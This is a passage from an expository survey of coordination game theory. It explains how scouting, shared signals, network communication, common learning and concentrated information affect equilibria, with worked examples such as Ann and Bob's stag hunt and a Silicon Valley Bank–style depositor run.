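Ann gains 1 from the risky action if Bob also takes it and loses 2 if he doesn't. Her critical belief is therefore 2/3, as in the earlier examples, and the safe action is risk dominant.

Each round has three stages. Ann and Bob first choose which action to prepare. Each then gets a private signal of what the other has prepared, which is correct with probability p. Finally, each decides whether to execute or revise. If both choose to execute, they carry out their prepared actions and the game ends. If either chooses to revise, they begin a new round. Each extra round multiplies the payoffs by δ, a number below 1 that measures the players' patience, and players who never execute get 0.

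Scouting alone doesn't remove the bad equilibrium. If Bob always prepares the safe action, Ann will never find him doing anything else, so she may as well prepare the safe action too. But suppose that in each round, with probability ε, Bob mistakenly prepares the risky action and executes it whatever he sees. Ann could then prepare the risky action every time, call off the round whenever Bob seems to have prepared the safe one, and wait for a mistake.

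If her scouting is almost perfect, this plan is worth

5ε/(1 − δ(1 − ε)).

Preparing the safe action and executing at once earns her 3(1 − ε) + 4ε = 3 + ε. Waiting is therefore better if

δ > (3 − 4ε)/((3 + ε)(1 − ε)).

| Chance of a mistake per round | Average number of rounds until one occurs | Patience needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.932 |
| 5% | 20 | 0.966 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.993 |

With mistakes in 5 percent of rounds, Ann is willing to wait if each extra round costs her less than about 3.4 percent of her payoff. (She must also prefer another round to executing alone for a payoff of 1, but this requires less patience.)

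Her scouting also has to be very accurate, because genuine opportunities are rare. If ε is 5 percent and p is 95 percent, half of her encouraging signals are false, and she would often take the risky action alone. With δ = 0.98, waiting is worth 2.5, less than the 3.05 she gets by playing safe. If p rises to 99 percent, waiting is worth 3.3. The break-even accuracy is about 98 percent.

This works because players can refuse a match. In the ordinary game, a player who takes the risky action must accept whatever the other player does. Here Ann can reject most of the bad matches and keep the good ones, so even a small chance that Bob will cooperate is valuable to her, and the same is true for Bob. As scouting becomes accurate and the loss from delay becomes small, the chance of cooperation that is enough to make a player always prepare the risky action falls to zero.

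Kuhle proves that the probability that both players take the risky action then approaches 1 in every equilibrium, provided both make mistakes at a fixed rate. A player who makes a mistake here prepares the risky action but carries it out only after an encouraging signal. In the same stag hunt, noise about the payoffs would favour the safe action.

However, p and δ may need to be very close to 1 for the result to guarantee much. With mistakes in 5 percent of rounds, Kuhle's lower bound on the probability of joint risky play is 98 percent if p and δ are both 0.9999, and 81 percent if they are both 0.999. If they are both 0.99, the bound guarantees nothing. The result also depends on mistakes occurring independently each round. If Bob might instead be a player who never makes mistakes, each disappointing round gives Ann more reason to think she is waiting in vain. Kuhle leaves persistent differences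 of this kind for future work.

Mistakes in the other direction do much less harm. If both players normally prepare the risky action, Ann still prefers it as long as Bob mistakenly prepares and executes the safe one less than a quarter of the time.

Ann might hope to persuade Bob just by refusing to execute. *Coordination via Delay* (Jin, Zhou and Brandenburger, 2020) studies a game in which such waiting can work. A player who could take the risk-dominant action immediately but waits signals that she intends to take the payoff-dominant action later. Kuhle considers this signal fragile in his own model, since nothing stops Ann from preparing the safe action in the next round. His result relies on neither this signal nor commitment. Some earlier procedures do rely on commitment, in that a player who has switched to the cooperative action can't immediately switch back, so the other can safely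 follow.

### When one player can force the outcome

Suppose that either player can force both to carry out their current plans without losing any payoff. Ann then loses her veto, because if Bob prepares the safe action and forces execution, she takes the risky action alone whenever she has prepared it. With mistakes in 5 percent of rounds, preparing the risky action earns her an average of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.2, while preparing the safe one earns her 3.05. It is therefore an equilibrium again for both players to prepare the safe action and force execution, no matter how accurate the scouting is or how patient the players are.

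Bob has a reason to force execution because he gets 4 if Ann takes the risky action while he plays safe, and only 3 if both play safe. If forcing costs more than 4, it is never worthwhile for a player who has prepared the safe action, and Kuhle's result holds again. A small cost may not be enough to restore the result. In an example with slightly different payoffs, Kuhle shows that the safe equilibrium survives when forcing costs 0.01, because a player who has prepared the safe action still forces execution after a signal that the other has prepared the risky one.

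The temptation disappears if the player who plays safe also gets only 1 from a mismatch. Bob would then rather start a new round than force a mismatch, if he is patient and mistakes are rare, and the equilibrium with forced safe play no longer exists. But with these payoffs the risky action is also risk dominant, so scouting is no longer needed to explain why players would choose it.

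## Signals shared within groups and networks

Ann doesn't need to scout if she and Bob get their information from the same source. For example, two depositors may read the same newsletter, or one may tell the other what he has heard about the bank. Ann can then infer something about Bob's evidence from her own evidence about the payoffs, so a single signal is both primary and secondary.

Most global games include only public and private signals. *Coordination with Local Information* (Dahleh, Tahbaz-Salehi and colleagues, 2016) allows for signals that reach some players and not others.

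### When one player knows everything the other knows

In their game, the safe action has a payoff of 0, and the payoff from the risky action depends on the state θ and on how many players take it. Each additional player who takes the risky action raises its payoff by at least some fixed amount, and a higher θ lowers it. As in other global games, one action is best at extreme values of θ whatever the others do: the risky action when θ is very low, and the safe action when it is very high. Expected payoffs are assumed to be finite. Before players see any signals, every value of θ is equally likely. Each player then sees one or more noisy signals of θ, and everyone knows who sees which signals.

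Dahleh and colleagues prove that there are several equilibria if two or more players form a group whose information is nested and no outsider sees any of the group's signals. Information is nested when the members can be ordered so that each has seen everything the previous member has seen.

Suppose Ann sees a signal x₁, while Bob sees both x₁ and a second signal, x₂. The risky action pays 1 − θ if the other player also takes it and −θ otherwise. Each signal equals θ plus an independent normal error with standard deviation σ.

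Bob's best estimate of θ is the average of the two signals. He knows what Ann will do, because he has seen everything she has. If she takes the risky action, he takes it too whenever his estimate is below 1. If she plays safe, he takes the risky action only when his estimate is below 0. So whenever his estimate is between 0 and 1, he does what she does, even though he is better informed.

Ann can't see x₂, but she knows that it rarely changes what Bob does. Suppose she takes the risky action at signals below a cutoff t. Just below the cutoff, Bob joins her unless his estimate is above 1, so the risky action earns her Φ(√2(1 − t)/σ) − t on average. Just above it, Bob expects her to play safe and takes the risky action only if his estimate is below 0, so it would earn her Φ(−√2t/σ) − t. The cutoff is an equilibrium if the first amount is at least 0 and the second is at most 0:

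Φ(−√2t/σ) ≤ t ≤ Φ(√2(1 − t)/σ).

(The article's version of this condition omits a factor of 2, which doesn't affect the conclusion.) With σ = 0.1, every cutoff from about 0.09 to 0.91 satisfies the condition. With σ = 1, the range is still 0.32 to 0.68. If Ann and Bob each had only a private signal, the single equilibrium cutoff would be 1/2.

Ann and Bob may therefore use x₁ to coordinate almost perfectly, or they may settle on a low cutoff and choose the safe action in most of the states where they would both gain from the risky one.

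Examples with players outside the group show why both properties of the group matter. In these examples, a player's payoff from the risky action is the share of the other players who take it, minus θ.

| Ann sees | Bob sees | Carol sees | Dan sees | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | x₁, x₂ | – | – | several |
| x₁ | x₁, x₂ | x₂ | – | one |
| x₁ | x₁, x₂ | x₂ | x₂ | several |
| x₂, x₃ | x₁, x₃ | x₁, x₂ | – | one, if the errors are large enough |

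When Carol joins the game, Bob can work out from x₂ what she will do, so he no longer just follows Ann. Ann finds him harder to predict because she doesn't know what Carol has seen. Ann and Carol are now as unsure of each other as players in an ordinary global game, and each has a cutoff of 1/2.

If Dan also sees x₂, he and Carol can predict each other exactly, and there are again several equilibria. No group has both properties in this case, so the condition is sufficient for multiple equilibria but not necessary.

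In the last row, every two players share a signal, but each also has one that the other lacks. The proof that the equilibrium is unique works when σ is above about 0.33, but does not cover more precise signals.

### How many people see the same signal

Dahleh and colleagues also work out how far apart the equilibria can be if each player sees exactly one signal and the errors are very small. Their formula has a simple interpretation. The possible cutoffs form a range centred on 1/2, and the width of the range is the probability that two players chosen at random see the same signal. For twelve players, this gives:

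| Who sees what | Chance that two players see the same signal | Possible cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve signals, one player each | 0 | 0.50 |
| Six signals, two players each | 9% | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| Three signals, four players each | 27% | 0.36 to 0.64 |
| Three signals, seen by ten, one and one | 68% | 0.16 to 0.84 |
| One signal, seen by all | 100% | 0 to 1 |

In any finite group, two players who share a signal are enough to create several equilibria, even if both are unimportant. In a very large population, however, the range of possible cutoffs shrinks to a single point unless a non-vanishing share of the players see the same signal. Even a substantial share may have little effect. If a tenth of the population reads a newsletter and everyone else has a private signal, the probability that two random people both read it is 1 percent, and the possible cutoffs run only from 0.495 to 0.505.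 If half the population reads it, they run from 0.375 to 0.625.

These results assume that everyone knows who sees which signals. Dahleh and colleagues show that if at least two players see each signal, nearly every equilibrium survives some doubt about who sees what, as long as the expected pattern is likely enough. When Carol and Dan share a signal and a cutoff, they change their actions at the same point. Each therefore strictly prefers the risky action just below the cutoff and the safe action just above it, and a small doubt isn't enough to change either preference. The theorem doesn't cover the example with only Ann and Bob, because only Bob sees x₂.

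A shared source creates several equilibria only if players know that they have understood it in the same way. If Ann and Bob read the same report but each misreads it by a tiny, independent amount, they play an ordinary global game with a single cutoff of 1/2.

### Signals passed between neighbours

People also learn what others know by talking to them. In the model of Rospuskova and colleagues, the state is good or bad with equal probability. Each player in an infinite network gets one signal, which matches the state with probability a, and the signals are independent given the state. Players then pass signals on until each has seen all those within r links of her. A player's risky action pays off only if the state is good and all her neighbours take it too.

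When r is large, every player is nearly certain of the state, and neighbours have seen almost the same signals. Whether players can coordinate depends on a version of common belief in which each player considers only her neighbours' beliefs. A player has first-order network q-belief if she gives the good state a probability of at least q. She has second-order network q-belief if she gives probability at least q to the event that the state is good and all her neighbours have first-order network q-belief. Each higher order is defined in the same way from the order below, and a player has network q-belief if she has it at every order.

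Network q-belief requires each player to have beliefs only about her neighbours, whereas common q-belief requires beliefs about everyone. The neighbours' beliefs depend in turn on their own neighbours, and so on through the network. In the equilibrium with the most risky play, players take the risky action exactly when they have network q-belief, where q is the critical belief. Rospuskova and colleagues say that network common learning occurs if, for every q below 1, each player's probability of having network q-belief in the good state approaches 1 as r grows.

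### Why a line fails

Suppose the players stand in a line, a is 0.6 and the critical belief is 2/3 as before. If r is 1, each player sees her own signal and those of her two neighbours. Ann is at position 0 and sees three good signals. She can't rule out that the signals at positions 2, 3 and 4 are all bad, in which case the players to her right would see the following:

| Position | Signals seen | Unseen signal that would make the next player play safe |
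|---|---|---|
| 3 | bad, bad, bad | – |
| 2 | good, bad, bad | a bad signal at 4 |
| 1 | good, good, bad | a bad signal at 3 |
| 0 (Ann) | good, good, good | a bad signal at 2 |

The player at position 3 thinks the state is probably bad, so she plays safe. The player at 2 might be facing such a neighbour. Even in the good state, the signal at 4 has a 40 percent chance of being bad, so the player at 2 thinks her neighbour has at most a 60 percent chance of joining in that state. She needs 67 percent, so she plays safe as well. By the same reasoning, the player at 1 plays safe when she sees two good signals and a bad one, and Ann plays safe when she sees three good ones.

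A larger r only makes the chain longer. Even if Ann saw 2,001 signals, all of them good, she would still have to play safe. Her neighbour on the right sees all but one of the same signals, plus one that Ann doesn't see, and that signal is bad with probability 0.4 however many others Ann sees. This is a contagion argument like the one in the electronic mail game, with distance along the line in place of the number of messages. The overlap doesn't help as it did when Ann saw x₁ and Bob saw x₁ and x₂, because neighbours on a line each see a signal that the other doesn't.

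Rospuskova and colleagues prove that all-safe play is the only equilibrium on a line whenever q exceeds a. The result extends to any network containing a path along which each player sees at most m signals that the previous player didn't, provided the players at the two ends have no signals in common. In such a network, all-safe play is the only equilibrium whenever q exceeds 1 − (1 − a)^m.

More accurate signals can make coordination possible on a line. Suppose the accuracy a is 0.9 and at least two-thirds of the signals a player sees are good. Each neighbour sees at least as many good signals as she does if the one signal that the neighbour sees and she doesn't is good. In the good state, this holds for both neighbours with probability at least 0.81, so risky play can sustain itself when the critical belief is 2/3. But for any accuracy below 1, some critical beliefs are too high for risky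 play to sustain itself, so network common learning fails on a line.

### Why a grid succeeds

On a two-dimensional grid, each player has four neighbours and sees all the signals in a diamond around her. The number of signals that a neighbour sees and she doesn't now grows with r:

| r | Line: signals seen | Line: neighbour's extra signals | Grid: signals seen | Grid: neighbour's extra signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
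| 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 21 | 1 | 221 | 21 |
| 100 | 201 | 1 | 20,201 | 201 |

Ann can predict the average of many unseen signals more accurately than a single one. In the good state with a = 0.6, one unseen signal is bad with probability 40 percent, while the chance that most of 201 unseen signals are bad is about 0.2 percent. She is therefore surer of what her neighbour on the grid believes, even though he has more information that she lacks.

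In the equilibrium that Rospuskova and colleagues construct, a player takes the risky action only if most of the signals she sees are good and she also sees enough good signals in every large region that she shares with some group of other players. The second condition is needed because a player might see plenty of good signals overall but mostly bad ones in the area that a neighbour also sees.

Suppose Ann's signals pass this test. Any large region that her neighbour checks consists of a part she can see, which has already passed, and possibly a part she can't. Any unseen part contains many signals, so it almost certainly has enough good ones. The number of regions to check grows no faster than (2r + 1)⁴, while the chance of failure in each falls exponentially with r. So for large r, Ann can be almost certain that her neighbours' signals pass the test too. In the good state, nearly everyone's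 signals pass, so network common learning occurs.

The proof also covers grids with more dimensions and other networks with a similar overall shape. Nobody has yet found a necessary and sufficient condition or determined whether small local changes to a network could alter the result.

Players on a line can coordinate more efficiently than players on a grid if they only need to match one another. *Local Coordination and the Geometry of Social Networks* (Hutchcroft, Rospuskova and Tamuz, 2026) shows this in a model with no payoff state, where players have to agree on something like which side of the road to drive on. The difficulty is breaking ties the same way as one's neighbours, which is easier for people who have seen nearly the same things.

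### Learning over time

Evidence can also build up over time without anyone passing it on. *Common Learning* (Cripps, Ely and colleagues, 2008) studies two players who each get a new private signal every period and eventually learn the state. The players commonly learn the state if, for every q below 1, the true state eventually becomes common q-belief with probability at least q. The paper proves that this happens if each signal has finitely many possible values and the signals are independent over time, even if the players' signals within a period are correlated.

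If Ann's signals tell her nothing about Bob's beyond what they reveal about the state, then once she knows the state and enough time has passed, she can be confident that he knows it too. Any further correlation between their signals complicates this, because an unusual run of signals may lead Ann to think that Bob has had one as well.

If Ann's signals have been unusual, she will expect Bob's to be less unusual. Suppose that in the good state 60 percent of each player's signals are good, and that Bob gets a good signal with probability 80 percent when Ann gets a good one and 30 percent when she gets a bad one. If only half of Ann's signals have been good, she expects 55 percent of Bob's to have been good, which is closer to the normal 60 percent. She also expects him to think that 57.5 percent of hers were good. After enough periods, the event that both players' shares are reasonably close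 to 60 percent is therefore q-evident. Cripps and colleagues show that if there are infinitely many possible signals, a player may not expect the other's signals to be closer to normal than her own.

The same pull explains the difference between the line and the grid. On a line, Ann's neighbour has only one signal that she lacks, and its randomness outweighs any pull towards the normal share. On a grid, the neighbour has 2r + 1 such signals. The pull grows in proportion to the number of these signals, but the randomness grows only with the square root of that number.

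In an early draft, Cripps, Ely and colleagues (2006) give an example in which both players learn the state but never commonly learn it. Ann knows the state from the start. In each period she gets a whole number, and Bob gets either the same number or the next one up, much like the counts in the electronic mail game. In period t, Bob assigns the good state a probability of either 1/t or 1 − 1/t, so he becomes ever more certain of the state. But whatever the numbers are, Bob thinks Ann's may be one lower than his, in which case she would think his may be that low too, and so on down to 0, where Bob is almost sure that the state is bad.

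Common learning is a long-run result, and correlated signals can slow it down. Awaya and Krishna (2025), in *Commonality of information and commonality of beliefs*, consider signals where a single piece of good news proves that the state is good. In their example, two players each get good news with probability 80 percent per period in the good state, and never in the bad state. The players' news in the good state is either independent or positively correlated.

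Whether players can coordinate on the risky action depends on a player who has had good news exactly once. She knows that the state is good, but among those who know, she is the least confident that the other player knows too. If her confidence is at least the critical belief, there is an equilibrium in which everyone who knows takes the risky action. If it is lower, she plays safe, which leads players with more good news to play safe too, so nobody ever takes the risky action.

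| Number of periods | Her confidence, independent news | Her confidence, correlated news |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% |
| 2 | 96% | 94% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 98.7% |

With one period of news, correlation helps coordination, because a player's good news suggests that the other player had good news too. With more periods, she has had mostly bad news, and correlation makes her think the other player has too. If the critical belief is 95 percent, two periods of news are enough for coordination when the news is independent but not when it is correlated. Basak and colleagues likewise base their measures of similarity on what players believe about one another after seeing their own signals.

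### A message that prevents common learning

Talking can also prevent common learning that would have happened without it. *Communication, Timing, and Common Learning* (Steiner and Stewart, 2010) gives an example in which Bob knows the state from the start and Ann discovers it at a random time. Suppose she has a 10 percent chance of discovering it each period. If they don't talk, then after 50 periods Bob is more than 99 percent sure that Ann knows the state, and Ann knows that he is, so the state is close to common knowledge.

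Suppose Ann automatically sends Bob a message when she discovers the state. The message always arrives, after one or two periods with equal probability, but it is undated. Bob does not reply. Ann and Bob then never reach common 2/3-belief in the good state.

For example, suppose that Ann discovered the state in period 10, her message arrived in period 12, and it is now period 1,000. Bob can't tell whether she sent it in period 10 or 11, and he thinks there is a 47 percent chance that it was period 11. If she had sent it in period 11, she would have thought there was a 50 percent chance that it would arrive in period 13. If it had arrived then, Bob would have thought there was a 47 percent chance that she sent it in period 12. The chain continues until it reaches a case in which Ann still hasn't discovered the state in period 1,000 and has to play safe. A probability of 1/3 is enough to make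 a player cautious, and every link is more likely than that, so neither player ever takes the risky action.

If Ann dates the message, Bob knows when she sent it, and after two periods she knows that he has it. Common learning then occurs as before. Steiner and Stewart prove that dating messages preserves common learning for any fixed number of messages, provided none are lost. But if the players exchange confirmations forever, even dated messages can prevent common learning when very long delays are frequent enough.

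A chance that messages get lost also solves the problem. If Bob hears nothing for a very long time, he concludes that the message was lost, not that Ann is still uninformed, so he becomes confident that she knows the state even if he never hears from her. Lost messages do more harm in the electronic mail game because Bob relies on them to learn the state himself.

### Groups in which everyone talks to everyone

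Some people will act only if they are certain that enough others will join them. *Communication and Coordination in Social Networks* (Chwe, 2000) examines which networks allow such people to coordinate when they can tell their neighbours whether they are willing to take part.

Suppose four people are each willing to join a protest if at least three take part in total, and each knows only whether she and her neighbours are willing. If the four are linked in a square, Ann knows that she and her two neighbours are willing, which makes three. But each neighbour is also linked to the person in the opposite corner, and Ann doesn't know whether that person is willing. If that person were unwilling, each neighbour would know of only two willing people, herself and Ann, and might stay at home. Ann can't be certain that her neighbours will join, so she stays at home, and the others do the same for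 the same reason.

The same four links could instead connect three of the people to one another and the fourth to just one of them. Each of the three then knows that all three are willing, and knows that the others know it. Their willingness is common knowledge among them, so they can protest together.

Chwe finds that the smallest networks sufficient for coordination arrange people in stages, from initial adopters to late ones. Through the links, people in each stage learn about the earlier stages and gain common knowledge within their own. Chwe's *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action* identifies cliques, groups in which everyone is linked to everyone else, as the source of this common knowledge. The same paper finds that spreading out the people most eager to act can help, but spreading them too widely can do harm.

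Players on the grid can coordinate without large cliques because they tolerate some doubt. If they required certainty, even a very large r wouldn't be enough, since a run of unseen signals is always possible.

### Would people share honestly?

Passing signals along a network requires players to report them honestly, whereas two depositors who read the same newsletter don't rely on each other's honesty. Rospuskova and colleagues assume that players reveal their signals truthfully, which they justify partly by noting that the players are in a coordination game.

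Even so, the players' interests aren't identical. A player who plays safe gets 0 whatever her neighbours do, while a player who takes the risky action needs all of them to join. If the others believe Ann's reports, she can gain, and never loses, by describing a bad signal as good. The lie makes her neighbours more willing to take the risky action, and if the other signals convince her that the state is bad, she can still play safe and leave them to bear the loss.

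Ann would have no reason to lie if everyone saw every signal, because players with the same information would agree on when to act. But on a large network, a neighbour may stay out because of a few bad signals that Ann knows are unrepresentative, and she would like to reassure him by exaggerating. If everyone does this, the reports stop being informative.

Steiner and Stewart leave incentives out of their model too, but they explain why players might keep communicating even when it hurts them. Ann can't avoid this harm by staying silent, because it comes from Bob's expectation that she will write. In some settings, players communicate in every equilibrium even though common knowledge would make them better off, because each message quickly improves the first few levels of their beliefs.

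## Which kinds of similarity in information help coordination

A shared signal can create several equilibria, but most people's information is only partly similar. Basak and colleagues use a bank run to show that higher correlation, the obvious measure of similarity, can go with less coordination. They propose a measure that works better in a large class of coordination games.

### More correlation, smaller runs

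Ann and Bob each decide whether to keep their money in a bank or run. The bank's health, θ, is −1/2, 1/2 or 3/2. Running always pays 0. Staying pays θ if the other depositor stays and θ − 1 if the other runs. Whatever the other does, running is best when θ is −1/2 and staying is best when θ is 3/2. When θ is 1/2, staying pays 1/2 if the other stays and −1/2 if the other runs, so each depositor wants to do whatever the other is more likely to do.

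Suppose the three states are equally likely, and each depositor gets a low, middle or high signal. Both signals are low in the worst state and high in the best. In the middle state, each depositor has a 20 percent chance of a low signal, 40 percent of a middle one and 40 percent of a high one. A depositor with a low signal always runs, because her estimate of θ is below 0, and one with a high signal always stays, because hers is above 1. A depositor with a middle signal knows that θ is 1/2, so her choice depends on what she expects the other depositor to do.

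The table shows three ways the two signals might be related in the middle state. Each depositor's own chances are the same in all three.

| Signals in the middle state | Independent | More correlated | More concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both low | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Both middle | 16% | 4% | 22% |
| Both high | 16% | 16% | 22% |
| One low, one middle | 16% | 28% | 16% |
| One middle, one high | 32% | 44% | 20% |
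| One low, one high | 16% | 4% | 16% |
| Correlation | 0 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

In the equilibrium with the largest run, depositors run if their signal is low or middle. This is an equilibrium only if a depositor with a middle signal thinks there is at least a 50 percent chance that the other depositor's signal is also low or middle.

| Beliefs at a middle signal | Other low | Other middle | Other high | Is the large run an equilibrium? |
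|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 40% | 40% | yes |
| More correlated | 35% | 10% | 55% | no |
| More concentrated | 20% | 55% | 25% | yes |

When the signals become more correlated, the chance that the other depositor will run falls from 60 to 45 percent, and a depositor with a middle signal prefers to stay. In the only remaining equilibrium, depositors run only when their signals are low. In the middle state, the largest average share of depositors who run falls from 60 to 20 percent.

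Correlation rises here because the two depositors now rarely get opposite signals. But most of the cases in which both got middle signals have also disappeared. Correlation does not show this loss because it averages over all the signals a depositor might have had.

The example needs some asymmetry between good and bad news, as Basak and colleagues point out in an appendix. If high and low signals were equally likely in the middle state, a depositor with a middle signal would never think the other's signal was more likely than not to be high, so the large run would remain an equilibrium. Their own version has an asymmetric prior and starts from independent signals with rare errors, so there are very few opposite pairs to remove. The reversal therefore requires a finely tuned prior in that version. If each signal is right 80 percent of the time, the large run disappears only when the prior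 probability of the worst state is between about 29.52 and 29.63 percent.

### Concentration along the diagonal

In a grid with Ann's signals as rows and Bob's as columns, the matching pairs lie on the diagonal. Basak and colleagues therefore name their measure concentration along the diagonal. It compares two joint distributions of signals, F and G, that give each player the same chances of each signal. Let F_s(s′) be the probability that a player with signal s assigns to another player having signal s′. F is more concentrated than G if, for every signal s,

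F_s(s) ≥ G_s(s), and F_s(s′) ≤ G_s(s′) for every other signal s′.

Whatever signal a player sees, she thinks it at least as likely as before that another player has seen the same signal, and no more likely than before that the other has seen any particular different signal. Equivalently, for every set of signals K that contains her own, she gives at least as much probability as before to the other's signal being in K.

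The more correlated distribution in the example fails this test because, when a depositor has a middle signal, the chance that the other signal is also middle falls from 40 to 10 percent. The more concentrated distribution passes, although its correlation is lower. It moves probability from pairs with one middle and one high signal to pairs with two middle or two high signals.

The main theorem concerns private-value games, in which a player's own signal determines her payoffs. For example, each firm may know what a new technology is worth to it but not what it is worth to others. A player with signal s gains α(s) + β(s)h(A) from the risky action, where A is the number of others who take it, β is never negative and h is an increasing linear function. F is more concentrated than G if and only if, in every such game, each symmetric pure-strategy equilibrium under G is also an equilibrium under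 F. F being more concentrated is also equivalent to the highest equilibrium participation never being lower under F than under G in any such game and, separately, to the lowest never being higher.

To prove the first direction, take an equilibrium under G in which players take the risky action at the signals in K. Under F, a player whose signal is in K expects at least as many others to have signals in K as under G, so the risky action is at least as attractive. A player whose signal is outside K expects no more others to have signals in K than under G, so she still plays safe.

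For the converse, suppose F is not more concentrated than G. Then for some signal s* and some set K containing it, a player with s* gives K a lower probability under F than under G. Basak and colleagues construct a game in which the risky action is never worthwhile outside K and always worthwhile at the other signals in K. They set the payoffs at s* so that a player with that signal is indifferent under G when the others take the risky action throughout K. Under F she strictly prefers to play safe, so taking the risky action throughout K is no longer an equilibrium.

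The theorem requires h to be linear because the order controls only the expected number of others with similar signals. That is not enough when a project needs a minimum number of participants. Suppose three players each get a 0 or a 1, and only players with a 1 would consider taking part. Under G, either all three get a 1 or exactly one does, and these four cases are equally likely. Under F, nobody gets a 1 with probability 1/3, exactly two players do with probability 1/2 (each pair being equally likely), and all three do with probability 1/6. F is more concentrated, since a player with a 1 gives each other player a 2/3 chance of having one under F, compared with 1/2 under G. But the chance she gives to *both* others having one is only 1/3 under F, compared with 1/2 under G. If the project needs all three and the critical belief is 0.4, they can coordinate under G but not under F. For such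 games, Basak and colleagues use a stronger order, which requires every threshold number of similar signals to become at least as likely.

### When everyone's payoff depends on the same state

In a bank run, the payoffs depend on a common state that players observe imperfectly. Basak and colleagues use a weaker order of similarity for these games, based on ranges of signals. It requires that, for any range that includes a player's own signal, she thinks it at least as likely as before that another player's signal is in that range. An exact match need not become more likely. For example, a player with signal 2 may come to think that the other player is more likely to have a 3 and less likely to have a 4.

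If signals become more similar in this sense in every state where their joint distribution changes, every equilibrium in threshold strategies remains an equilibrium. The theorem again requires payoffs to be linear in the number of others who join. The converse also requires affine independence, which means that a player's beliefs about the state at one signal are never a weighted sum of her beliefs at other signals, with weights that add up to 1. This is possible only if there are no more signals than states, so the converse doesn't cover, for example, ten grades of evidence about whether a bank is sound or unsound.

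More concentrated information also makes common p-belief easier to achieve. A player's belief about the state at each signal doesn't change, so she believes an event with probability at least p at the same signals as before. But at each of these signals she thinks the other player is at least as likely as before to believe the event too, and the same is true at every higher level of belief.

Similarity within each period doesn't guarantee similarity over time. Basak and colleagues use this fact to explain why correlated news can prevent coordination in Awaya and Krishna's two-period example.

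### Larger runs and smaller ones

More similar information can make the largest possible run larger and the smallest one smaller. In the more correlated case above, depositors run only on low signals. Now move some probability from pairs with one middle and one high signal to matching pairs, so that both signals are middle 8 percent of the time and both are high 20 percent of the time. A depositor with a middle signal then thinks there is a 55 percent chance that the other depositor's signal is low or middle, and the large run becomes an equilibrium again.

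If we swap the high and low signals in the middle state, the same change helps the bank. Before the change, a depositor with a middle signal thinks there is a 55 percent chance that the other depositor's signal is low, so she runs in every equilibrium. After the change, she thinks the chance is 45 percent, and there is a new equilibrium in which she stays. A regulator who expects depositors to play the worst equilibrium should therefore prefer less similar information, while one who expects the best equilibrium should prefer more similar information.

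Basak and colleagues motivate their paper with Silicon Valley Bank's collapse in 2023. In their account, many depositors read the same information about the bank on Twitter and reacted to it in the same way, which may have enabled a run that would not otherwise have happened. They cite news reports and empirical studies by Cookson and colleagues and by Gam and colleagues, but don't test the explanation themselves.

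Heavy use of Twitter before a bank run wouldn't confirm that more similar information made the run possible. The theorems hold each depositor's own information about the bank fixed and change only how it relates to other people's. Twitter could also have brought worse news about the bank, turned private worries into public information, or shown depositors that others were already leaving. To separate these explanations, we would need evidence of what depositors who had read the warnings believed others had read. Even then, greater similarity would explain why a large run was possible, but not why depositors chose that equilibrium.

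The effect also depends on players wanting to match one another. In congestion games, where each player prefers to stay out if others go in, more concentrated information shrinks the set of symmetric equilibria. Protests combine both motives, because people need others to join but may also hope to benefit without taking part. In a related paper, Basak and colleagues find that more similar information helps protesters when regime change is hard to achieve and hinders them when it is easy.

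### When a small change in information has a small effect

Concentration along the diagonal compares how alike players' signals are under two information structures, but it doesn't show whether the structures are close enough for players to behave in nearly the same way. In *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures*, Bergemann, Morris and Veiel (2024) look for the weakest notion of closeness that guarantees such similar behavior in every game with finitely many actions. Matching many levels of belief is not enough, because the risky action is still eliminated in the electronic mail game, where many levels match.

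The almost-common-knowledge topology is a rule for which information structures count as close. Two structures are close if, under each of them, it is very likely that the players have approximate common knowledge (common p-belief with p near 1) that their beliefs are close to ones that could arise under both structures.

Their theorem states that this is the coarsest topology that makes equilibrium outcomes continuous. If two structures are close, each equilibrium outcome under one is close to an approximate equilibrium outcome under the other. If they aren't, the outcomes differ substantially in some game. The theorem assumes finitely many payoff states. Players may also coordinate through random devices that reveal nothing about the state or about others' beliefs, so the theorem covers more than Bayes-Nash equilibria.

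The bank example shows why the theorem refers to approximate equilibria. If a depositor with a middle signal thinks there is a 49 percent chance that the other depositor will run, the large run is no longer an equilibrium. But she loses only 0.01 on average by running anyway, so the large run is still an approximate equilibrium.

To prove continuity, Bergemann and colleagues carry an equilibrium over from one structure to the other wherever it is approximate common knowledge that beliefs are close. Players expect the others to follow it too, so they lose little by doing so. To prove the converse, they build a game that rewards players for accurately reporting their beliefs up to some level. Players who report beliefs that are possible only under the first structure also have a dominant action in a second, two-action game. Contagion spreads this action to others under the first structure,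 as in the electronic mail game, but it never starts under the second because nobody has such beliefs.

The formula for closeness in the 2024 draft has a gap, because it depends on which beliefs can arise but not on how often they arise. Suppose the good and bad states are equally likely, and a public announcement reveals the state with probability 0.9 under one structure and 0.1 under the other. The same beliefs can arise under both, so the formula gives a distance of 0. But with a critical belief of 2/3, Ann and Bob can both take the risky action up to 45 percent of the time under the first structure and only 5 percent under the second. The theorem therefore needs at least one more condition, that the two structures produce similar beliefs with similar probabilities. The gap doesn't matter when the state is common knowledge under one of the structures, because the prior then determines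 how often each belief arises.

### Why accurate signals may be far from common knowledge

An information structure is close to common knowledge of the state if the true state is very probably common p-belief with p near 1. Some of the earlier models pass this test as their errors vanish, and others don't:

| Information | Does it approach common knowledge? |
|---|---|
| One unconfirmed letter to each player | yes |
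| Electronic mail game | no |
| Electronic mail game with reports of the other's count | yes, if messages and reports both become reliable |
| Independent signals about two possible states | yes |
| Global game | no |

Accuracy alone doesn't explain these differences. Suppose the state is equally likely to be good or bad, and each player independently gets the right signal 99 percent of the time. A player with a good signal is 99 percent sure that the state is good and 98 percent sure that the other player's signal is good too. So when the state is good and both signals are right, the players have common 0.98-belief that the state is good.

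In a global game, players can measure the state very accurately and still be far from common knowledge. However accurate the signals are, a player whose signal is at the edge of a range assigns only a 1/2 probability to the other player's signal being inside it. The theorem of Bergemann and colleagues doesn't directly cover a continuous state, but the obstacle is the same as in the electronic mail game.

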